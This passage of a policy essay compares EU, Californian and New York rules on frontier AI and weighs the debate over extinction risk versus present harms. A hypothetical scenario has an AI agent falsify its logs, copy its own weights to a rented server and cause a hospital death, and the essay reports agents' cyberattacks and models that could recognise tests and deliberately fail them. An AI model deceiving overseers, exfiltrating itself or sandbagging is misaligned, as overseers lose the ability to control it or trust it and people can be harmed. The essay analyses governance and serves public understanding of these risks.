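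Finally, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for mistakes in its tests and safeguards. It may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary withhold or recall the model. By the day of release it normally sends the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a report that justifies its decision and states what would invalidate that justification.

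This is the closest thing in force to a legal bar on releasing a dangerous model, and it goes further than the Seoul commitments because an official reads the company's reasoning. But the company still writes the criteria for what is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge a weak framework only if its staff understand the tests as well as the company's do. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs doubted that the office had enough such staff. They wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit, and thought nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

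### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

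The Commission has had its full powers for only four months. When it opened a case against the social network X under the EU's law on online platforms, it took two years to issue a first fine, in December 2025. At the same speed, the first penalty under this chapter could concern a model that its developer replaced long before. For loss of control, the power to restrict a model matters more than the power to fine, since a fine after the event would not help.

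### California's first attempt

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. An early version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, offered developers a "positive safety determination" if they could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability. Yudkowsky had wanted developers to meet a similar standard of proof, but nobody knew how to prove such a thing about a large language model.

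The version legislators passed was more modest. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to have a written safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. An outside auditor would check compliance every year.

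Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

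Newsom's first objection is true, but it is a reason to regulate some small models as well, not to exempt the large ones. Meeting his second would have turned the bill into something like the European tiers, which suit a hiring tool because its danger depends on where people use it. The tiers are much less suited to a model that can explain how to make a pathogen, because such a model is dangerous in anyone's hands, whatever its maker sells it for.

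### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It has the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, so Newsom's objection to counting computation cannot have been decisive. The duties, however, had changed considerably. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, require developers to be able to shut a model down, or require audits. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

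SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the company's share price does not count as damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or an act equivalent to a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

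Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the danger from models they use internally. This covers research agents that a company never sells, which the AI Act may miss. The law also protects employees with safety responsibilities who report serious dangers.

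New York followed a similar path. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced most of the text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law sets lower fines than the original and, unlike earlier drafts, does not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers.

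| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training calculations | More than 10²⁵, as a presumption | More than 10²⁶, costing over $100 million | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Company revenue | No threshold | No threshold | Over $500 million for most duties | Over $500 million for most duties |
| Deaths | No fixed number | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
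| Damage | No fixed sum | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| First report of an incident | 2 to 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
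| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

New York kept some features of its own. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies their owners and contacts. Large developers pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further reporting rules. A bill before the New York State Senate (2026) would let that office set minimum standards to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill would restore some of what the amendments removed, but it was still in committee in May.

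### One incident under two sets of rules

Suppose a company that has signed the Code has revenue of $2 billion, trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations and sells it in Europe and California. Once it knows that the model will pass 10²⁵ calculations, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must complete its safety framework within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before release. California requires it to publish a framework and a report on the model on its website, but lets it black out trade secrets.

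On 1 February 2027 its engineers discover that an agent running on the model has falsified its activity logs and copied the model's weights to a rented server. Three days later they learn that the copy has disabled a hospital's computers for several hours and that a patient has died.

| What the company knows | European rules | California rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February: false logs and copied weights, but nobody hurt | Report to the AI Office by 6 February | Report to the Office of Emergency Services by 16 February, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
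| 4 February: a death | Report to the AI Office by 14 February | Report to the Office of Emergency Services by 19 February, and tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if more lives are in imminent danger |
| Later | Update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | May amend its first report |

In Europe the company also reports to national authorities where the law requires it. Its first report describes the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, and a later one must analyse the root cause. The company must also reassess the model, because the incident has undermined the case for releasing it. California requires only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. If the model also operates in New York, the company must tell the new office there within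 72 hours.

The most important difference is in the first row. In Europe, a model's theft of its own weights is reportable even if no one is hurt. In California, copied weights count only if someone dies or is injured. Otherwise, reporting depends on whether the model's deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. The company makes that judgment first, and has an obvious reason to decide that it did not.

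SB 1047 and New York's original bill would have covered more near misses than SB 53 does. The New York State Senate's text covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this provided demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The cyberattacks that OpenAI's agents carried out in the summer of 2026 would be a strong candidate under that provision. Nobody was hurt, so SB 53 would require a company to report such an episode only if the agents had deceived it to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

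The enforcement powers also differ. If the company hides the incident, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, while the Commission can fine it up to about $60 million. The Commission can also order the model off the European market, a power SB 53 doesn't give to any Californian official.

### What the laws took from the argument about extinction

The mechanisms in these laws come largely from the existential-risk literature. Before Bostrom and Yudkowsky, few people would have thought to ask a software company whether its product might deceive it or resist being switched off. California's legislators named "loss of control" among their reasons for SB 53.

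SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people does not come from arguments about extinction. A single airliner crash can kill far more than 50 people, and the world's population is more than 160 million times larger than the threshold. Someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy can still support a law against disasters that harm 50 people. Someone who fears extinction can also support a low threshold, because smaller failures may be the only warning. But SB 53 treats a risk to 51 people the same way as a risk to everyone, whereas Bostrom's reasoning would justify far greater precautions against a risk to everyone.

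SB 53 covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, and a court is unlikely to apply those words to the one-in-a-hundred-million reductions in risk in Bostrom's calculation. The harm must also come from a "single incident", which excludes the passive, gradual form of loss of control. The law also exempts the federal government's lawful activity, so it does little to address the war between great powers that Dafoe feared.

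Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act forbids building or releasing a dangerous model. A company could publish a framework that tolerates a high risk of losing control, follow it and break neither law. It has some reason to keep its promises vague, because it can be fined only for breaking those it makes. A company that drops a promise, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt, must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

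Disclosure is still useful because it gives governments evidence they would otherwise lack, and lets customers, employees and investors see when a company's plan is reckless. Lawmakers who are unsure how serious the danger is can learn from the reports before they impose stricter rules. But this approach relies on learning from failure, as product regulation does, and Bostrom rejected that method for existential risks. The Code comes closer to his view by requiring a decision before release, and it invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess.

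### Should the law count calculations?

Computing power is a practical threshold. Models trained with more of it can generally do more, and a developer can work out the amount before training starts. Outsiders can check the figure against the chips and electricity used, and small companies can tell that the rules do not apply to them. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that lawmakers chose 10²⁵ as an initial figure to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies then made. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended such thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

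The main objection to these thresholds is that the same number of calculations produces increasingly capable models. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today could be matched in about 27 months by one that takes less than 10²⁵, which would fall below both the Californian and the European thresholds. Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer, and none of the thresholds includes that computation. Sara Hooker concluded in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that such thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail.

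A fixed threshold also catches too many models as computing gets cheaper. The Code's chairs assumed that the strictest duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They suggested raising the figure or adding capability tests. Raising it would exempt companies that have fallen behind, but also more of the efficient models that worry Hooker.

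The chairs wanted to regulate only risks specific to the frontier. That is a reasonable way to use a small staff, but it lets a model leave the strictest class without becoming any safer. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2028, when better models had overtaken it. California's legislators accepted that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and left the problem to a future law.

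Computation is therefore useful for deciding which developers to question, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. The AI Act uses it roughly in this way, because the Commission can add a model below the threshold and a developer can contest the presumption. California and New York include the threshold in their legal definitions, so their laws don't cover a dangerous model that falls below it. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes by January 2027 and annually after that, but only legislators can make them.

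### Who may regulate: Washington or the states

Congress could override both state laws, and SB 53 expressly yields to federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump instead issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act soon afterwards, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes.

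The privacy group EPIC has contested every such federal move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Its claim about the president is well supported, since an executive order is not a statute. Its claim about agencies is less certain, because Congress has sometimes given agencies the power to override state rules.

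In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, leading laboratories would face audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

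Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. People worried about extinction might welcome that exchange, because neither state can block a release. But depending on how widely Congress wrote the override, those worried about biased hiring software could lose protection under a state law and get nothing in return. The state laws were still in place in late November, and still in dispute.

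### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Of all these measures, it follows most directly from the argument about extinction, because it would stop developers from building the dangerous system instead of asking them to describe the danger.

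The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use. The same objection applies to any law of this kind. A ban that applied only to finished superintelligence might come too late to enforce, so legislators have to name warning signs. The likely signs are matters of degree. The Code's list of capabilities that can lead to systemic risk includes working autonomously, planning far ahead, using tools and recognising a test, and today's leading models can do all of these to some extent. A developer of an ordinary coding assistant could not tell from such a list whether she was breaking the law.

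Legislators could set a measurable level for each trait, as the Code's tiers do, but they would have to revise the levels often and rely on tests that a capable model might recognise and deliberately fail. Supporters of a pause may reply that covering some existing systems is acceptable, or even the purpose, if those systems are already too close to the danger. That position is coherent, but they would have to defend the loss of products that people use every day.

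Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current term ends in January. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This ban would target the step that Good identified in 1965 and would not affect most products. METR found that AI already accounts for much of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, so lawmakers would have to decide how much a model may contribute to building its successor.

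## Whether concern about extinction crowds out present harms

Many people who study AI's present harms object to laws about catastrophic risk, largely regardless of how the laws are drafted. They argue that talk of extinction diverts attention, money and legal protection from people AI has already harmed, and that this suits the companies that build AI. Bareis and colleagues hold a version of this view. Some people who fear extinction make the opposite accusation, that a focus on present harms leaves the gravest danger ungoverned. Both are claims about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against them.

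### The charge of distraction

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, blame an ideology they call TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements. These include transhumanism, which aims to enhance people through technology, and effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, presents their thesis that the drive to build general AI is rooted in twentieth-century eugenics. They think many of the eugenicists' prejudices survive in the movement to build it, and that its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

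Gebru and Torres put AI's enthusiasts and its most frightened critics in the same group. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says that both imagine a future of space colonies and digital minds, and differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everyone before that future arrives. Gebru says she could once avoid such people because much of the field laughed at them, but they are now at the forefront of the field's funding and get in the way of her work.

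The movement's intellectual history may explain who joined it and whose idea of a good future it promotes. That history can't show whether a powerful AI would resist being switched off, because an argument with disreputable origins can still be correct.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously. But they object that calculations like Bostrom's settle the priorities in advance, because they count so many future lives that no harm to living people can outweigh them. They also think extinction is a convenient danger for a company to worry about, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't, whereas a rule against discriminatory software costs it money this year.

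The objection is sound against Bostrom's calculation, but Hubinger warned about the next decade. Anyone who believes that warning has enough reason to act for the sake of people already alive.

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) add that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead public debate about the ethics of their own products. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, worries about who gets the blame, noting that many reports of the Hugging Face incident described OpenAI's model as having "gone rogue". He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She blames the company's security and says staff could have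 switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention.

Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger are sincere in their warnings, but wants journalists to ask how Hubinger arrived at his figure of more than 10%. His later article for Prospect, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, wrongly presents extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were making the argument long before companies sold chatbots, as Ball partly acknowledges by mentioning *Superintelligence*. The industry took up their argument later and gave it a much larger audience.

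### The reverse charge

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, takes its title from the principle that the bigger the possible disaster, the less evidence people should need before taking it seriously. Extinction is irreversible, whereas a tenant who wrongly loses her housing benefit can appeal and perhaps get the money back.

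The best evidence for this charge is that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. But the proposal also failed to cover ordinary harms from those models, such as a chatbot inventing a crime and attributing it to a real person. The officials' mistake was to regulate only specific uses, and someone who cared solely about present harms could have noticed it.

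*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel after that year's pause letter as a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between two groups. If that is right, some people may accept or reject the claim that concern about extinction distracts from present harms depending on which group makes it. The claim needs testing separately for public concern, research, funding and law, because it could be true of only some of them.

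### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans, Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 recruited 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks. Others read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

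Participants then rated different outcomes. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group.

| What people rated | Scale | First test | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |
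| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so they adjusted their results for the chance of false positives. Only the two increases in the first row and the +0.18 clearly remained statistically significant. People who read about extinction became more worried about it, with no consistent sign that they became less worried about anything else. In Study 3, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

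The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. A drop is the result expected if the distraction argument is right. Study 3 did not reproduce it, and judging by the reported figures, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely for the people in that study. But the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, and the studies had different designs. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each rated one example of each kind of risk, while those in Study 3 rated all the examples. The drop is a reason to repeat the experiment in Britain, but it is weak support for a general conclusion.

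*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the experiments as a refutation of the distraction argument. They refute the version in which a person has a fixed amount of worry, but they provide much less evidence about legislators. A survey respondent can raise her score for extinction without lowering her score for bias, but a parliamentary committee that has ten days for hearings and uses two for extinction has eight left for everything else, even if its members care about bias as much as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines, which may differ from that of several months of news coverage.

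The public seems to respond less to warnings about extinction than to present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. An organisation seeking support for a law against extreme risks might therefore do better to talk about jobs, and that would be unlikely to distract people from present harms.

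### Research

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for the divide between safety and ethics researchers. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442. They called a paper "pure" if it matched terms from only one list and "mixed" if it matched both, and classified authors by adding up their papers. They then mapped which authors had written papers together.

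Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp, either safety or ethics. If researchers had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about half, so the divide is real. But their data also show that 51% of researchers with two or more papers had published on both subjects. The percentages they give for safety, ethics and the whole network fit together exactly if there was no third group, so they seem to have left these mixed researchers out of the calculation or assigned each to a side. Either way, the 83.1% figure does not reflect this overlap between the camps.

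Roytburg and Miller also say in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. In their results, they attribute this to the best-connected 5% of authors, who lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people in any research network have a great many co-authors, and little of it is specific to safety and ethics.

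They also found that a chain of up to five collaborations could link 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, below the 21.5% they expected by chance. Such a chain could link only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly less connected to each other than to safety researchers.

The keywords are another reason for doubt. "Testing", "validation" and "honesty" count as safety terms, while "trustworthy AI" and "AI regulation" count as ethics terms. In a trial on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the safety list wrongly matched 41.3% of the papers it should have rejected, and the ethics list 56%. The language model removed many irrelevant papers, and people who checked a sample of its decisions agreed with more than 90% of them. But the keywords still determined whether each remaining paper was classed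 as safety, ethics or mixed. A fairness paper that mentions testing would count as mixed, so the 51% may be too high as well.

Even an accurate map of the divide between AI ethics and AI safety research would not show that one field was taking anything from the other. Heart surgeons and dermatologists seldom write papers together, but that is not evidence that one specialty is harming the other. The sample contains 2,959 pure ethics papers and 2,874 pure safety papers, so ethics does not appear to be crowded out. But that balance depends on the choice of conferences, since two of the twelve specialise in AI ethics and together supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers.

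### Money

Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. The figure comes from a 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI, and they give no comparable total for work on present harms. They also looked at Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements in late August 2025, which seemed to offer more research jobs on speculative dangers than on effects on society, but two companies' vacancies at one time are weak evidence for a claim about a whole field.

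To show that the money crowded something out, a critic would need to know where it would otherwise have gone. Jecker and colleagues give a hint when they note that the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that his view favours moving resources away from present concerns such as global poverty. They also quote another philosopher, Amia Srinivasan, who asked sarcastically why anyone would buy anti-malarial nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". If donors switched from mosquito nets to AI safety, people at risk of malaria lost out. That may be a serious moral objection, but it doesn't show that research on biased algorithms lost funding.

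Public budgets provide a better case for crowding out. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped its work on bias but kept its work on loss of control. As the critics would predict, an official with one team and one budget had to choose between them. But the government's stated reason was national security, and a minister with no concern about superintelligence could have made the same decision.

### Law

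Critics can cite the EU's Digital Omnibus as evidence that concern about extinction crowds out present harms. It delayed the duties for high-risk uses but left the rules on systemic risk on schedule, so protection for people facing present harms comes later. But the standards that support those duties would have been late even without concern about extinction.

The United States fits the argument less well. Fear of superintelligence cannot explain why the Trump administration told NIST to revise its framework, since the president does not share that fear. Congress has left bills about superintelligence in committee but has acted on a present harm by passing the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI.

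Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy's fellowship scheme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that Open Philanthropy had access, but Loi and colleagues do not identify any protection against present harms that Heinrich gave up. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports resistance from a House of Lords committee, which called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

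Present protections are most at risk when legislators bargain. If Congress passed the September 2026 Senate draft with an override broad enough to cancel state rules on biased hiring software, that would be a clear case of crowding out. People on both sides could prevent it by insisting on a narrower override.

The evidence that the companies prefer to talk about extinction is mixed. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future* observes that Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction soon after suggesting that regulation might force OpenAI to leave Europe. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which is consistent with such a preference. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which covered only catastrophic harm. The companies seem willing to discuss extinction in general terms but to dislike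 binding rules on any subject.

### Attempts to reconcile the two camps

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, argued that near-term and long-term concerns are connected and that splitting them is a mistake. A year later Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone tried to replace the split with something more precise. According to *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021), Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions on which people's views vary: how capable the AI is, when its impacts occur, how certain those impacts are and how extreme they are.

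The surveillance-backed dictatorship that Dafoe feared does not fit neatly under "near-term" or "long-term". The necessary technology largely exists, the effects could last for generations, their likelihood is uncertain and the harm is extreme. The four dimensions help people see what they disagree about, but they do not settle how much certainty a minister should demand before spending money.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas had worked on opposite sides of the supposed divide. Stix was coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI while she wrote the paper, and Maas worked at CSER. They borrowed an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same action for different reasons and leave the reasons unsettled. It suits urgent practical problems when nobody can resolve the underlying dispute soon. They cite the Universal Declaration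 of Human Rights as an achievement that such agreements made possible.

They thought the two camps could agree in this way on norms for publishing risky research, limits on military AI, measures against disinformation, and protection from hidden manipulation. They also warned that a divided field would lose influence. In the 1970s, scientists and lawyers worked out shared standards for genetic engineering and helped start an informed public debate. By contrast, a public quarrel between two leading nanotechnologists in 2003 left their field with a reputation for irreconcilable division.

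In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offered a deeper reconciliation of concerns about extinction and present harms. In the "decisive" type, a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe. In the "accumulative" type, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse. This second type can occur without any single AI system being superintelligent or misaligned.

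Suppose there is a 10% chance of a great shock this century, and a healthy society would have a 1% chance of never recovering from it. The existential risk is 10% × 1% = 0.1%. If years of AI-driven distrust raise the chance of never recovering to 5%, the existential risk rises to 0.5%. Reducing disinformation would then reduce existential risk, whatever happens with superintelligence.

Loi and colleagues describe a similar path, from human rights violations through democratic decline to an inability to cooperate against existential threats, and complain that longtermists neglect it. So the critics and Kasirzadeh agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. The weak point is the 5%, because nobody knows how much any particular harm weakens society's ability to recover, and many injustices probably have no effect on it. The tenant who wrongly loses her benefits deserves a remedy even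 if her case makes no difference to humanity's survival, so judging it only by its contribution to existential risk leaves out what was wrong with it.

### Incident reports

A law requiring companies to report AI incidents is a good candidate for the kind of agreement Stix and Maas propose, though it is not among their examples. A rights lawyer could support it to learn about wrongful arrests and refused benefits, and a safety researcher could support it to learn about agents that copy themselves or deceive their overseers, without either having to accept the other's reasons.

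The Hugging Face incident shows how one report could serve both concerns. A root-cause analysis would identify which safeguards OpenAI had switched off, which matters to anyone who agrees with Melanie Mitchell that the company was responsible. It would also describe what the agents did with their unexpected access, which matters to anyone who agrees with Amodei that they were misaligned. Mitchell and Amodei could both be right, since a company can fail to guard a system that is also misaligned.

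The disagreement returns when an agency has to choose which incident reports to investigate. Suppose it receives 1,000 a year, 950 about harm to individuals and 50 about systems evading control, and can investigate only 100. If it ranks them by harm already done, it may never reach the 50 about control, but if it ranks them by the worst possible outcome, it may investigate all 50 and have capacity for only 50 of the other 950. Legislators could avoid much of the dispute by giving each kind of report its own staff and budget. Stix and Maas warn that an agreement on vague principles can hide a conflict without producing any policy, and an incident law that doesn't specify how to divide these resources would carry the same risk.

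### A halt to training

The two camps did not agree on a halt in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), arguing that AI's harms come from the acts of people and companies, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Margaret Mitchell, one of the critique's four co-authors, said the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Reuters also reported that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

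A pause would not have helped a defendant with an unfair risk score, because the courts could have kept using the software they already had. It might still have helped some of the people Gebru and her colleagues were defending, for instance by slowing the demand for badly paid data labelers. Gebru and Torres also have their own reasons to oppose general AI. According to Jaiswal (2025), they argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that nobody can safely build a system whose uses are undefined.

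Both camps could therefore vote for the same halt, but their different reasons would lead them to disagree about which systems it should cover and when it should end. The signatories of the pause letter expected training to resume, and even those who called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025 set conditions for lifting it. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for specific, well-defined tasks, so no safety test could persuade them to restart work on a general one.
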